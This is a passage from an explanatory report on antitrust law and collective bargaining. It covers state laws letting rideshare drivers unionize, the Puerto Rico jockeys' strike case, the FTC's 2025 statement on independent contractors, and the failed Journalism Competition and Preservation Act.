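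| | Massachusetts | California |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures that entitle an organization to a list of drivers | 5% of active drivers | 10% of active drivers |
| Signatures needed to represent all drivers | 25% of active drivers | 30% of active drivers |
| Who counts as active | Drivers with more than the median number of rides in the past six months | Drivers with at least the median number, among those with 20 or more rides in six months |
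| What happens at deadlock | Mediation, then arbitration that can cover pay | Mediation, then arbitration that cannot impose higher pay |
| Who must approve a contract | Drivers by vote, then the labor secretary | Drivers by vote, then the state board |

In California, an organization must be independent of the companies to qualify. It must also have experience in collective bargaining and at least five years of advocacy for drivers, or be affiliated with a body that has both. If a majority of active drivers have signed up, the board certifies the organization without an election. If between 30 percent and a majority have signed up, the board waits 30 days. During that time, a rival organization with 30 percent support can force an election, as can a driver who shows that 30 percent of active drivers want no union.

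The certified union bargains for every driver in the state. It bargains with the companies that together provide 95 percent of rides, and it can insist that they negotiate jointly. A contract binds all of these companies once those with at least 80 percent of rides approve it. The two largest, Uber and Lyft, must be among those approving, so each can veto the contract.

AB 1340 therefore lets large buyers coordinate as well as small sellers. Uber and Lyft would be fixing a price if they met on their own to settle what they would pay drivers, but the law gives them immunity while they bargain with the union. One practical reason for this is that if only Uber had a contract, Lyft could pay drivers less and undercut it, which would give Uber a strong reason to resist. The principle of offsetting greater power justifies coordination only among the drivers, so coordination between the companies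 has to be justified by the fact that they are bargaining with a union under state supervision. The law also leaves each company in control of its own fares and algorithm, so it doesn't permit them to agree on what passengers pay.

If talks fail, either side must wait until 210 days after the first request to bargain to ask for mediation, and can ask for an arbitrator up to 75 days after the board appoints the mediator. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Transportation network company drivers* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, lists what the arbitrator can then impose, including paid leave, appeals when a company shuts off a driver's account, and clearer information about earnings. The list does not include pay above the state's existing minimum.

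That limit comes from Proposition 22, the 2020 ballot measure that classified app-based drivers as independent contractors and guaranteed them minimum earnings. The arbitrator may recommend higher pay, and the companies have ten days to accept the whole package. If they refuse, and the two sides cannot agree on changes, the union can submit the package to the board without the raise. California's drivers can therefore force a decision on how companies deactivate their accounts but not on pay, while Massachusetts drivers can get an arbitrator's ruling on both.

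Neither law has yet faced a reported challenge like the Chamber's suit against Seattle. Clear authorization should be easy to show in California. Whether state supervision is adequate will depend on how officials review the contracts. In *FTC v. Ticor Title* (1992), the Supreme Court denied immunity to title insurers that had set rates jointly, because state officials could have rejected the rates but had not really examined them. The union and the companies could likewise lose immunity if a board approved whatever they sent it. California's legislators evidently expected lawsuits, since AB 1340 excuses a company from any provision that a court blocks and gives the parties 30 days to negotiate a replacement.

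### Where the unions stand

Massachusetts certified the App Drivers Union in May 2026, and the union says it now represents more than 70,000 drivers. Its 100-member bargaining committee began talks with the companies in August. By mid-November the two sides had a tentative agreement on grievances and arbitration but disagreed about deactivations, as Solis (2026) reported in *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks*. Mike Vartabedian, the union's principal officer, said the companies had locked out drivers who shared a name with someone else, and that facial recognition had locked out others after they shaved. Lyft replied that drivers should have "meaningful recourse" but that it must be able to act quickly on serious safety concerns.

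Drivers rallied in Boston on November 17 to press for a first contract before the busy Thanksgiving week (Forry, 2026, *Uber and Lyft drivers rallied at Bayside lot for first union contract*). The negotiators had not yet discussed pay, and Solis expected the talks to last at least several more weeks.

California is several months behind. The California Gig Workers Union, backed by the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), announced in May 2026 that it had filed its signatures. The board found in August that these met the 30 percent threshold, and no rival was eligible to challenge the union. The board certified the union on September 9. *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* (Leathley, 2026) reports that organizers then planned to survey drivers before opening talks. Even if the union had asked to bargain the day it was certified, it could not have demanded mediation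 before April 2027.

The law firm Proskauer predicted in *Fast Tracking Union Representation* (September 2025) that California's bill could become a national template. Illinois passed a similar law in August 2026, and legislators in Minnesota have introduced a bill. The three existing laws cover close to a million drivers, if the campaigns' own counts are right.

### The antimonopolists' part

Unions did most of the organizing and lobbying behind these laws. The antimonopolists contributed arguments and, for a few years, some protection from federal enforcers. The Open Markets Institute had been asking since 2018 for contractors to have the same right to bargain as employees. The FTC had opposed Seattle's drivers in court, but within a few years it changed course under Lina Khan. *The Gig Worker Question* (Madsen 2024) reports that all of the agency's Democratic commissioners indicated they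 would not prioritize pursuing contractors who organize.

Madsen objects that enforcers' restraint leaves drivers uncertain, because it depends on who holds office. Restraint also doesn't stop private lawsuits, and a private party brought the case that Seattle lost. A state law protects drivers more firmly and meets most of the conditions set by the movement's theorists. The drivers are small, they face a much stronger buyer, and a public body must approve the bargain. That approval is close to the accountability that Sanjukta Paul wants in return for coordination rights.

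### Fares and the number of rides

Critics expect passengers to pay for any raise. Nobody has measured this, because no contract exists. If Uber and Lyft have monopsony power, better pay could bring more drivers and more rides, as in the nurse example. Otherwise, the companies would probably raise fares and passengers would take fewer trips.

Driving for Uber differs from nursing at the town's only hospital, though, because almost anyone with a suitable car can start. Higher pay per trip may attract new drivers, who then compete for the same passengers. Drivers would wait longer between rides, so their hourly earnings would rise less than the contract suggests, possibly much less. Passengers might get quicker pickups.

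When the Governor of California (2025) announced the deal behind AB 1340, Robert Rivas, the speaker of the state assembly, promised both better pay and cheaper rides. The obvious source of savings was a companion bill, SB 371, which cut the insurance that the companies had to carry for accidents with underinsured drivers. Lower insurance costs could reduce fares even if a union contract raised them, so it will be hard to tell from fares alone what effect bargaining had.

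### A minority's choice

A union can win the right to represent every driver without majority support. In California it needs signatures from 30 percent of active drivers, and only about half of the drivers with at least 20 rides count as active, so the threshold is about 15 percent of that group. In Massachusetts the equivalent figure is about 12.5 percent of drivers. Under federal labor law, signatures from 30 percent of employees only entitle a union to an election. SEIU 1021 (2026), a California branch of the union, said in May that it had "tens of thousands" of signatures. If that meant fewer than 100,000, the signers made up under an eighth of the 800,000 drivers the campaign claims. Aere (2026), in *California Uber, Lyft drivers set to form union*, reported that some San Diego drivers did not support the union.

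California's legislators defended the threshold by pointing out that many drivers work briefly or rarely and have less at stake. Drivers who oppose the union can refuse to join or pay dues, and drivers vote on any contract. A petition from 30 percent of active drivers can force a vote on removing the union, although usually not in its first year or while a contract is in force.

These safeguards may be weaker than they look, because a driver who opposes the union has to find tens of thousands of others who work alone in their cars, without the list of names that the state gives the union. California could have met most of this objection by always requiring an election, which should not be very burdensome since the law already provides for voting by phone. But if drivers reject the union, they still have no vote on their terms of work, because Uber and Lyft set those terms alone.

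### Giving up on employee status

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who want drivers to have more power. Fong (2026), in *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing*, asks whether unions that bargain for contractors help legitimize the companies' business model. As contractors, drivers do not get the federal minimum wage or workplace safety protections. Fong cites an industry estimate that the median driver grosses $21.92 per hour of driving. Rideshare Drivers United, a California drivers' group, puts average take-home pay at about $6.20 an hour. The second figure is lower mainly because it subtracts drivers' expenses and counts time spent waiting for passengers. Both figures come from organizations with a stake in the debate, but if actual take-home pay is anywhere near the lower one, a legal minimum wage would be worth more to many drivers than a modest raise through bargaining.

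Rideshare Drivers United also attacked the deal behind AB 1340, complaining in *AB 1340 Giveaway!* that Uber and Lyft would save millions on insurance while lawmakers had not promised drivers "a dime". The arbitration rules partly support this complaint, because the insurance savings were certain but any raise will need the companies' consent. The group was more conciliatory when the union reached its threshold in August 2026, but it warned that winning real changes would take much more than bargaining.

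Supporters can reply that AB 1340 took no employment rights from California's drivers, who had already lost the fight over employee status. Uber, Lyft and their allies spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, voters passed it, and the state's highest court upheld it.

It may make those rights harder to win later, though. AB 1340 does not cover drivers whom a court or the federal labor board finds to be employees, because federal law governs employees' bargaining. It also prohibits any contract that changes drivers' status. If the union helped its members become employees, it would lose its certification under AB 1340 and have to organize them again under federal rules. That probably makes the union less eager to fight for employee status.

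British Columbia instead changed its law in 2023 to classify platform workers as employees, which allowed about 1,000 Uber drivers in the city of Victoria to unionize. In April 2026 they won a contract, the first of its kind in North America. Victoria's drivers have both employment rights and a contract, but they needed a government willing to reclassify them. The American laws cover far more drivers, but none has yet received a raise as a result.

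## The Puerto Rican jockeys' strike and the Federal Trade Commission's 2025 statement on contractors

Drivers in Massachusetts and California turned to their states because it was unclear whether federal law already protected them. The labor exemption allows workers to organize, bargain and strike over pay and conditions without breaking antitrust law, but for decades courts and enforcers mostly treated independent contractors as ineligible. In 2022 a federal appeals court applied the exemption to striking jockeys without deciding whether they were employees. The FTC extended that reasoning to contractors in general in January 2025, days before the neo-Brandeisians lost control of the agency. If the court and the FTC are right, many contractors have been free to bargain together since 1932.

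### The text of the exemption

Hovenkamp (2026) recounts in *Antitrust and the Labor Cartel* that Senator John Sherman drafted an exception for workers, but the Senate deleted it before passing the Sherman Act. Employers and prosecutors soon used the Act to break strikes. Twelve of the first thirteen successful suits under it were against unions, according to the FTC's 2025 *Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity by Workers*.

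Congress responded with the Clayton Act of 1914. Under section 6, human labor "is not a commodity or article of commerce", and antitrust law does not forbid labor organizations or their legitimate work. Section 20 restricts injunctions in disputes over the terms of employment. Judges read both sections narrowly and kept stopping strikes. In response, Congress passed the Norris-LaGuardia Act in 1932, which removed most of the federal courts' power to issue injunctions in a "labor dispute". The Act defines this as any controversy over terms or conditions of employment, whether or not the two sides "stand in the proximate relation of employer and employee". In 1941 the Supreme Court read the two laws together as generally protecting labor from antitrust liability.

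In the 1932 Act, Congress gave a reason close to Sanjukta Paul's. It declared that government had helped property owners organize in corporations, which left the unorganized worker "commonly helpless" to get acceptable terms. But workers can use the exemption without proving that they are weak. They need a labor dispute and a genuine labor organization, which doesn't have to be a recognized union. The organization must act in its own interest and must not combine with outsiders such as employers. Courts have added a separate exemption for the bargaining process between unions and employers, which protects the employers too. It covers the National Football League's team owners as well as its players, some of whom are very rich.

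The dispute over contractors is about whether the word "employment" includes their work. In 1947 Congress expressly excluded contractors from the National Labor Relations Act, which gives employees a right to bargain. It never added such an exclusion to the antitrust exemption. One side can argue that Congress meant to leave contractors protected, and the other that it saw no need to exclude people the exemption had never covered.

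### Fishermen and stitchers

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Columbia River Packers Association, Inc. v. Hinton* (1942) concerned a fishermen's union on the Pacific coast. Its members owned or leased boats worth between $100 and $15,000 and sold their catch to canneries. The union demanded that one company stop buying from nonmembers. When the company refused, the members withheld their fish until it could no longer operate normally. The justices found no labor dispute. They described a quarrel "altogether between fish sellers and fish buyers", in which the sellers wanted to stay in business for themselves, free of an employer's control.

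The ruling depends on who owned the fish. A fruit picker paid by the basket is also paid by results, but the grower owns the fruit, so a strike for a higher rate would be a labor dispute. A fisherman with a $100 boat may be just as poor and as dependent on one buyer, but he owns the fish he sells. Congress had passed a separate law authorizing associations of fishermen, and the justices cited it as evidence that Congress saw them as sellers of goods.

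In *United States v. Women's Sportswear Manufacturers Association* (1949), the Court considered people who came closer to selling pure labor: stitching contractors who sewed Boston wholesalers' fabric into clothing. Their association had got the wholesalers to use only its members. The Court acknowledged that a stitching contractor "furnishes chiefly labor", but said his machines, rent, overhead and profits made him "an entrepreneur, not a laborer". That reasoning is still the biggest obstacle for anyone who brings equipment to the job.

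### The lawyers who pleaded a public benefit

The lawyers in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) brought almost no equipment to their work. About 100 of them regularly defended poor people accused of crimes in Washington, D.C., and earned nearly all their income from it. The city paid them $30 an hour for work in court and $20 for work outside it. They lobbied for at least $35, but a bill to raise the rates failed despite wide support, and in August 1983 the mayor told them there was no money for an increase. Their association organized a boycott, and on September 6 about 90 percent of the regulars stopped taking new cases.

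Within ten days, the city's leading justice officials feared that the courts would collapse. The mayor offered $35 immediately and promised to support a later increase to $45 for work outside court and $55 for work in court. The lawyers accepted on September 19, and the city council approved the $35 rate the next day.

The FTC brought a case against the association. The lawyers answered that better fees would improve the defense of poor people. The agency's administrative judge agreed that they probably would, since more lawyers would sign up and each could take fewer cases. He proposed to dismiss the complaint because there was "no harm done". The commissioners overruled him. They found that the old fees had attracted enough lawyers and that the boycott would cost the city an extra $4 million to $5 million a year, about the same amount it had spent on these lawyers in 1982.

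An appeals court told the FTC to prove that the lawyers had market power, because their boycott was also a form of political expression. The Supreme Court reversed, saying it was "not our task to pass upon the social utility or political wisdom" of an agreement among competitors to withhold their services until the price went up. Competitors may lobby together for a law, but the lawyers had used a boycott to extract a higher price. The Court distinguished an earlier case, in which the Constitution had protected a civil rights boycott, because these lawyers wanted an economic advantage for themselves. Since every boycott sends some message, an exception for messages would have left a large gap in antitrust law.

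The Court also held that the FTC did not have to prove market power. The per se rule treats every price-fixing agreement among competitors as a threat to the market, even when the participants are too weak to control the price. Weak sellers therefore need an exemption, because they cannot defend a price-fixing agreement by showing how small they are next to their buyer, which is the defense neo-Brandeisians would most like them to have.

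The lawyers never claimed the labor exemption, so the justices did not decide whether 100 lawyers who sold their working hours to a single buyer were in a labor dispute.

### Three days without races

Puerto Rico has one racetrack, the Hipódromo Camarero in Canóvanas. Horse owners there hire jockeys race by race, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Confederación Hípica de Puerto Rico, Inc. v. Confederación de Jinetes Puertorriqueños, Inc.* (FindLaw). Since 1989 jockeys had earned $20 a ride, about a fifth of the mainland rate, and those who finished in the top five also shared the prize money. A government agency had put this pay structure into its regulations.

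On June 10, 2016, several jockeys delayed a race to protest weigh-in procedures, and racing officials fined them. Two jockeys' associations disputed the fines and tried to negotiate with the horse owners over pay and conditions. The talks failed, and the regulators declined to mediate. Thirty-seven jockeys then refused to race from June 30 to July 2, and the track canceled all three days of racing.

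The owners' association and the track sued under section 1, naming the jockeys' spouses as defendants too. A federal judge ordered the jockeys back to work and later made the order permanent, ruling that contractors could not claim the labor exemption. The judge also awarded the plaintiffs $1,190,685, triple their losses, as antitrust law provides. Split evenly among the 37 jockeys, that would have been about $32,000 each, or the pay for about 1,600 rides at $20.

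The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Puerto Rico and four New England states, reversed the decision in April 2022 and ordered the judge to dismiss the case. It expressed no opinion on whether the jockeys were contractors, because the Norris-LaGuardia Act's definition of a labor dispute does not require the two sides to be employer and employee. The court held that the key question was "whether what is at issue is compensation for their labor". Following the fishermen's case, it said the exemption covers disputes over wages for labor but not disputes over the price of goods.

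The same court had ruled against an earlier generation of jockeys in 1979, but it had not considered the exemption then. The owners also argued that the strike was aimed at the government, because the government controlled the jockeys' pay. The judges found that the owners could have paid for some work, such as exercising the horses, without permission, and could have asked the regulators to raise the rate. They added that political motives do not cancel the exemption when the strike centers on a dispute between workers and those who employ them, in a broad sense of "employ." This could matter to employees of AI companies who call for a slowdown.

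*Puerto Rican Jockeys' Win Will Stand in Suit Over 2016 Strike* (Bloomberg Law, 2022) reports that in July the First Circuit refused to rehear the case. The owners petitioned the Supreme Court, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had earlier opposed Seattle, filed a brief. The justices declined to take the case, according to CertPool's docket, *Confederación Hípica de Puerto Rico, Inc. v. Confederación de Jinetes Puertorriqueños, Inc*. Their refusal does not endorse the ruling, which binds only the federal courts in the First Circuit. Massachusetts is in that circuit, so its drivers could cite the jockeys' case if their state immunity failed, but California is outside it.

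### The FTC changes its mind

The FTC sided against Seattle's drivers in 2017, but Lina Khan began to move the agency away from that position soon after becoming its chair. According to Competition Policy International, she warned Congress in a September 2021 letter that contractors who organize could face prosecution and private lawsuits. She urged lawmakers to consider a bill exempting their organizing from antitrust law, but Congress did not pass one.

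A year later the FTC adopted a policy statement on gig work. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Announces Policy Statement on Gig Work Enforcement*, the FTC complained that companies controlled their workers without taking responsibility for them, and that concentrated markets let them hold down pay. Patterson Belknap's *FTC Commissioner Endorses Exempting Organizing Gig Workers From Antitrust Liability* adds that the FTC cited the jockeys' ruling and said it would no longer focus on gig workers who organize. This changed only the FTC's priorities and left open whether their organizing was legal.

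In an April 2023 speech, Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya argued that the jockeys' strike was legal, speaking for himself and not the agency. He said that senators had worried about workers' combinations from the first debates on the Sherman Act, and that Congress had made employment status irrelevant in 1932. A 2024 law review article by Bedoya and Bryce Tuttle, a former aide, set out the history at length.

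On January 14, 2025, the FTC took the same position by a vote of 3 to 2. Under its policy statement, the exemption can protect contractors who provide labor services and act together for better pay or working conditions, however the company classifies them. The FTC relied partly on *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), in which the Supreme Court interpreted the phrase "contracts of employment" in a 1925 law, passed seven years before the Norris-LaGuardia Act. The justices concluded from dictionaries of the period that the phrase meant agreements to do work, including work by contractors.

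The statement does not protect people who bargain over finished products or mainly over the return on their capital. The FTC also thought it would often exclude highly paid professionals with their own businesses. The statement does not give anyone a legal right. The FTC promised not to take enforcement action against protected contractors even if another appeals court disagreed with the First Circuit, but it acknowledged that private plaintiffs could still sue, as the horse owners had.

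Two Republican commissioners dissented without addressing the law. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, objected that the outgoing commission, which he wrote "has no future", should not announce plans days before President Trump's inauguration.

### Whether the statement still stands

Ferguson became chair later that month, but the statement seems to have remained in effect. As of July 2026, the FTC had put no notice of withdrawal on its announcement, and the online regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert still listed the statement as adopted in its entry *Federal Trade Commission policy statement clarifying antitrust liability exemption for independent contractors*.

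The new leadership has dropped other labor policies from Khan's time, including her ban on noncompete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival (WBHM, *Under Trump, the Federal Trade Commission is abandoning its ban on noncompetes*). It may have left the statement on contractors alone because the statement is easy to ignore. Slaughter (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, hopefully quoted Ferguson's support for "protecting competition in labor markets". But that phrase normally refers to stopping employers from restraining competition for workers, so a person who favors it could still oppose letting contractors act collectively.

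Courts have not settled the question since. In November 2026, Hovenkamp called the status of contractors "contentious" and thought the jockeys' ruling was narrow because it covers people who supply only their labor. The same month, the Labor Department issued a new rule for telling contractors from employees under wage law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) said the rule would let employers hire contractors "with confidence". The rule does not decide who may claim the antitrust exemption, but if companies use more contractors as a result, more people will need to know whether they qualify for it.

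### The case against the FTC's reading

The Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, published a critique, *Parting Shots*, the week the statement appeared. It expresses its author's opinion, not the society's. *Parting Shots* first argues that the statutes refer to employers and employees throughout. On this reading, the phrase about the "proximate relation" of the two sides protects employees who picket a company other than their own employer, but not people who have no employer.

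That is a reasonable reading, but an early case fits it badly. In *New Negro Alliance v. Sanitary Grocery* (1938), the Supreme Court protected members of a community group who picketed a store because it would not hire Black workers. The picketers were not the store's employees, and the group was not a union. Critics can answer that the dispute still concerned employment at the store, and the justices made that point four years later when they ruled against the fishermen. Whether a jockey's ride counts as employment then depends on what "employment" meant in 1932. *New Prime* supports the FTC on that question, although the justices were interpreting a different law.

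The critique also goes too far in contending that the rulings on the fishermen, the stitchers and the trial lawyers are all inconsistent with the FTC's view. The fishermen sold goods, the stitchers had machines and overhead, and the trial lawyers did not raise the exemption. A stronger objection to the FTC's view is a 1981 footnote in which the Supreme Court said that a party claiming the exemption must be a genuine labor organization "and not an independent contractor or entrepreneur". The FTC replied that the remark played no part in the decision, since nobody disputed that the actors' union in that case was genuine. A future court could still apply the remark as written, and it would owe the FTC's opinion no deference.

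The critique also makes a practical objection, that contractors would end up in a "legal no-man's land", able to strike but outside the National Labor Relations Act. They would have no right to make a company bargain and no protection if it dropped them for organizing. They would also escape the Act's limits on boycotting third parties. The critique adds that they could fix prices and divide up territories, but the exemption would not generally allow this because it covers only disputes over pay for labor and working conditions. The rest of the objection seems correct, and it supports laws like California's, which require companies to bargain. It is a weak reason to leave contractors open to triple damages until such laws pass.

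In *Remarks on the Issuance of the Labor Exemption Policy Statement*, Bedoya (2025) answered critics by pointing to who gets sued. He described truckers with "one boss, one truck" who are told where and when to drive, and said the right to organize "doesn't go away if you get a 1099 instead of a W-2". Contractors receive the 1099 tax form, and employees receive the W-2.

### A car, a medical practice and a second truck

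Courts have mostly decided these cases by looking at what the workers supplied. The table includes several rulings that the FTC discussed in its statement. In one, according to Justia, the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a union to expel its self-employed "grease peddlers" in Los Angeles.

| Group | What they supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fishermen (1942) | Fish, caught from their own or leased boats | Not exempt |
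| Physicians (1943) | Medical care, through their own practices | Not exempt |
| Stitching contractors (1949) | Sewing, with their own machines and overhead | Not exempt |
| Grease peddlers (1962) | Grease | Not exempt |
| Horseshoers (1965) | Labor and horseshoes, for one price | Not exempt |
| Steel haulers (1970) | Driving, with their own trucks | Not exempt |
| Trial lawyers (1990) | Legal work | Exemption not argued |
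| Jockeys (2022) | Riding | Exempt |

An Uber driver supplies both labor and a car. Suppose drivers earn $30 an hour, spend $10 of it on fuel, insurance and wear, and demand a raise to $33. If they want the extra $3 for their time, the dispute looks like the jockeys'. If they want it to cover a $3 rise in hourly fuel costs, it looks more like the case of the steel haulers, whom a court ruled against because they wanted to run their equipment more profitably. In practice drivers would want both, and a judge would have to decide which demand was the main one.

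The drivers still have a good argument. Employees often bargain over mileage and tool allowances without being called entrepreneurs. Tuttle, in The Sling's *Gig Workers Should Be Allowed To Organize*, would exempt contractors whom the hiring company treats like workers rather than independent businesspeople. Under that test, it would matter more that Uber sets the fare than that the driver owns the car. Hovenkamp considers the issue unresolved, and the stitchers' case makes the drivers' position risky outside the First Circuit.

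A doctor in private practice raises the opposite difficulty. A consultation is almost entirely the doctor's own labor, so doctors demanding higher fees from an insurer could argue that they meet the jockeys' test. The physicians who lost in 1943 wanted to stop a prepaid health plan from operating rather than to get better pay. The FTC would probably exclude most doctors as highly paid professionals who run businesses. Running a business is a familiar ground for exclusion, but high pay is not, as the football players show. By considering pay, the FTC was in effect adding a test of weakness that Congress had left out.

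Washington's trial lawyers would do well under the test even with that addition. They earned modest fees, some may not have had an office, and they depended on one buyer. The FTC, which had prosecuted them, did not mention their case in its statement. If the FTC's test is right, the lawyers might have won by arguing that they were workers, without claiming a public benefit.

A trucker with one truck is in much the same position as the Uber driver. If the trucker buys a second truck and hires someone to drive it, the case for the exemption becomes much weaker, because part of the income now comes from capital and another person's work. Ownership is not always decisive, though. In 1968 the Supreme Court let a musicians' union deal with bandleaders who were themselves contractors and employers, because the bandleaders competed with union members for work. A truckers' union might similarly be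 able to include an owner who still drives, to prevent undercutting, but not be free to bargain over what the second truck earns.

Legal uncertainty can end a strike before any court rules. In 1999, port truckers across the country gave up a strike after the FTC sent a subpoena and their employers threatened to sue, according to Tuttle.

The legal scholar Hiba Hafiz argues that the First Circuit established no limiting principle for deciding when a dispute over wages becomes a dispute over prices. Legal Theory Blog's *Hafiz on an Institution-Focused Labor Exemption* (2026) summarizes an essay in which Hafiz rejects four possible tests and defends one that focuses on institutions, based on the language and policy of the two Acts. Two of the rejected tests would depend on the buyer's monopsony power or the sides' bargaining leverage, which matter most to the principle of offsetting greater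 power. Workers would find such a test hard to use, because 37 jockeys deciding whether to race would first have to predict how a court would measure the market for jockeys.

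## American news publishers and the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act

News publishers cannot rely on the labor exemption, however broadly courts read it, because they are businesses that sell a product. They have asked Congress for their own exemption, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act (JCPA), which would have let them bargain jointly with Google, Meta and a few other platforms over payment for news. A Senate committee approved the bill in 2022 and 2023, but Congress never passed it, partly because it divided people who agreed that Google and Meta had too much power.

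### The publishers' complaint

American newspapers long paid for their reporting with advertising. *Saving the News from Big Tech*, Peinert's brief for the American Economic Liberties Project, reports that 2,200 local papers have closed since the mid-2000s. The number of newspaper journalists has fallen by more than half since 2008.

The News/Media Alliance, the publishers' trade group, complains in *Congress Must Preserve Journalism in Alabama* (2025) that Google and Meta take most of the revenue that should go to publishers. Part of this complaint is about advertising. Google supplies the software that publishers use to sell ads and the tools that advertisers use to buy them, and it runs a large ad exchange. Publishers also object that the platforms display headlines and excerpts while paying little for them. Jennifer Bertetto, who runs the Pennsylvania newspaper company Trib Total Media,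 told senators that Google paid it $144,000 a year, according to Competition Policy International. The company's journalists cost about $7 million. Newspapers also declined for other reasons, as Shah acknowledges in *The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act*. Classified ads, for instance, moved to free websites.

A single newspaper can do little about the platforms' terms. It can block Google from crawling its site, but it would lose the readers Google sends, and Google would lose little. Even the New York Times got about 30 percent of its traffic from search engines and 11 percent from social media, according to *Countervailing Coordination Rights in the News Sector Are Good for the Public* (Paul and Singer 2019). If most newspapers blocked Google on the same day, Google might well have to pay them.

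Section 1 of the Sherman Act is an obstacle to publishers bargaining together with Google. If fifty independent publishers agreed on a fee, a court would probably call it price fixing. If they blocked Google until it paid, that would be the same kind of boycott the Supreme Court condemned in the case of Washington's trial lawyers. A chain that owns fifty papers can set one fee and block Google until it pays, because Section 1 covers only agreements between separate firms.

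### Who could join, and whom they could bargain with

The U.S. Senate's *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act of 2023* was the last version to win a committee vote. It would have let two or more news outlets form a "joint negotiation entity" after giving public notice and giving other outlets 60 days to apply to join. Each member would have had one vote, and the group could not have turned an outlet away because of its size or views.

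To qualify, a publisher needed professional journalists, weekly updates, a process for correcting errors, and at least a quarter of its editorial content on current public affairs. It also needed either $100,000 a year in revenue from its editorial content, a nonprofit owner, or an International Standard Serial Number, which libraries use to identify periodicals.

The bill excluded any publication with more than 1,500 full-time employees of its own. According to Peinert, this kept out only the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The cap applied to each publication, not its owner, so a chain could employ ten thousand people across two hundred papers and still join. Broadcasters had no cap, but a group that included them could not demand arbitration.

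| Outlet | Could join a group | Could demand arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Independent paper with 30 employees | Yes | Yes, in a group of publishers only |
| Chain whose papers each have under 1,500 employees | Yes | Yes, in a group of publishers only |
| Newspaper with over 1,500 employees | No | No |
| Owner of many local television stations | Yes | No |
| National television network | No | No |
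| For-profit startup with under $100,000 in revenue and no serial number | No | No |

The bill covered platforms that had at least 50 million monthly users in the United States and either a billion monthly users worldwide or an owner whose US sales or market value exceeded $550 billion. American Action Forum's *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act*, a critique from September 2022, lists Google, Meta, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft as the companies affected.

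### Bargaining, withholding and dividing the money

Once a group notified a platform, both sides had to negotiate in good faith over the terms of the platform's "access" to articles (acquiring, crawling or indexing them). They could not discuss how the platform ranked or moderated content. The platform could not make side deals that kept an outlet out of the talks, and it could not drop an outlet from search results or rank it lower as punishment for bargaining.

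At any point after the notice, the publishers could jointly withhold their articles. Without this power, permission to agree on a price would have helped them much less, because the platform could have refused the price and kept crawling their sites.

No public official would have had to approve the result. The JCPA would have required the parties to send their agreements to the FTC and the Justice Department, and the FTC to publish them, but neither agency could have rejected one. It had no equivalent of California's state board or the Secretary of Agriculture's power over farm prices. Its main safeguard was a six-year limit on the exemption, though agreements already made would have stayed protected.

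Publishers who won money in arbitration would divide it partly according to the share of their budgets they spent on journalists, which would "guide" 65 percent of the division. A paper that spent half its budget on reporters would have a better claim than one that spent a fifth, but the bill gave no formula for combining this with the papers' size. Publishers would have to tell the FTC each year how much of the money had gone to journalists, but the bill did not require them to spend any of it on journalism. The 65 percent rule appeared only in the arbitration provisions, so publishers who negotiated a deal could apparently divide the money as they liked.

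### Final-offer arbitration

If 180 days of talks produced no agreement, a group of publishers could take the platform to final-offer arbitration. Each side would submit one offer, and three arbitrators would have to choose one without changing it. Their decision would bind both sides for at least five years.

An ordinary arbitrator can pick a figure between the two positions, which gives each side a reason to exaggerate. Final-offer arbitration makes exaggeration risky because the arbitrators must choose one of the two offers. Suppose they privately think that a group's articles are worth $70 million a year, and the platform offers $20 million. If the publishers ask for $150 million, the platform's offer is closer, so they get $20 million. If they ask for $110 million, their own offer is closer, so they get $110 million. A platform that expected them to ask for $110 million would do better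 to offer $40 million, which would be the closer offer.

The better the two sides can predict the arbitrators, the closer their offers will be. A bolder offer brings a better result if it wins but is less likely to win, so each side stops where the two effects balance. Suppose both sides expect the arbitrators' figure to be around $70 million, with a bell-shaped spread of uncertainty, and care only about the average result. Their offers will then be about 2.5 standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of $10 million, the platform offers about $57 million and the publishers ask for about $83 million. With a standard deviation of $30 million, the offers are about $32 million and $108 million, and the arbitrators are equally likely to choose either. The right to crawl news had no well-established price, so the first arbitrations under the JCPA would probably have been closer to the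 second case.

The bill also tilted the arbitrators' choice toward publishers. Arbitrators had to consider what the articles added to the platform's revenue, but they could not subtract the value of the readers the platform sent back. Whether to count that value was the main economic dispute between the two sides, and the bill settled it before arbitration began. If a newspaper's articles earned Google $1 million a year and Google sent the paper readers worth $3 million, the arbitrators would count only the $1 million. In an ordinary negotiation, Google might pay nothing. Supporters could reply that papers depend on Google's traffic because Google dominates search, and that giving Google credit for the traffic would reward that dominance.

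### How the bill failed

David Cicilline, a Democrat, and Doug Collins, a Republican, introduced the JCPA in the House in 2019. The 2021 version would have given publishers four years to bargain collectively with platforms that had at least a billion users. By September 2022, when the Senate Judiciary Committee took up the bill, it also included the 1,500-employee cap. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sponsored the Senate bill.

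Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed an amendment to deny the exemption to publishers who discussed content moderation with the platforms, because he thought moderation disfavored conservatives. It passed 11–10 while a Democratic senator was absent with COVID-19, according to MediaPost. Klobuchar then withdrew the bill. IPWatchdog (2022) reported that she feared platforms could game the negotiations, presumably by raising moderation themselves. Two weeks later the committee adopted a Cruz amendment that limited the talks to pricing and terms, then approved the bill 15–7, according to The Rural Blog's *Senate panel sends Journalism Preservation Act to the floor* (2022).

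Supporters next tried to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. On December 5 a Meta spokesman said the company would have to consider "removing news from our platform altogether" if they succeeded, according to Fortune (2022). The defense bill came out the next day without the JCPA. The Hill's *News competition measure left out of defense spending bill after tech pushback* notes that advocacy groups that often oppose the technology companies had sided with them against the JCPA. Columbia Journalism Review's *Local news faces a political future* (2022) blames a well-funded lobbying effort that reached both parties.

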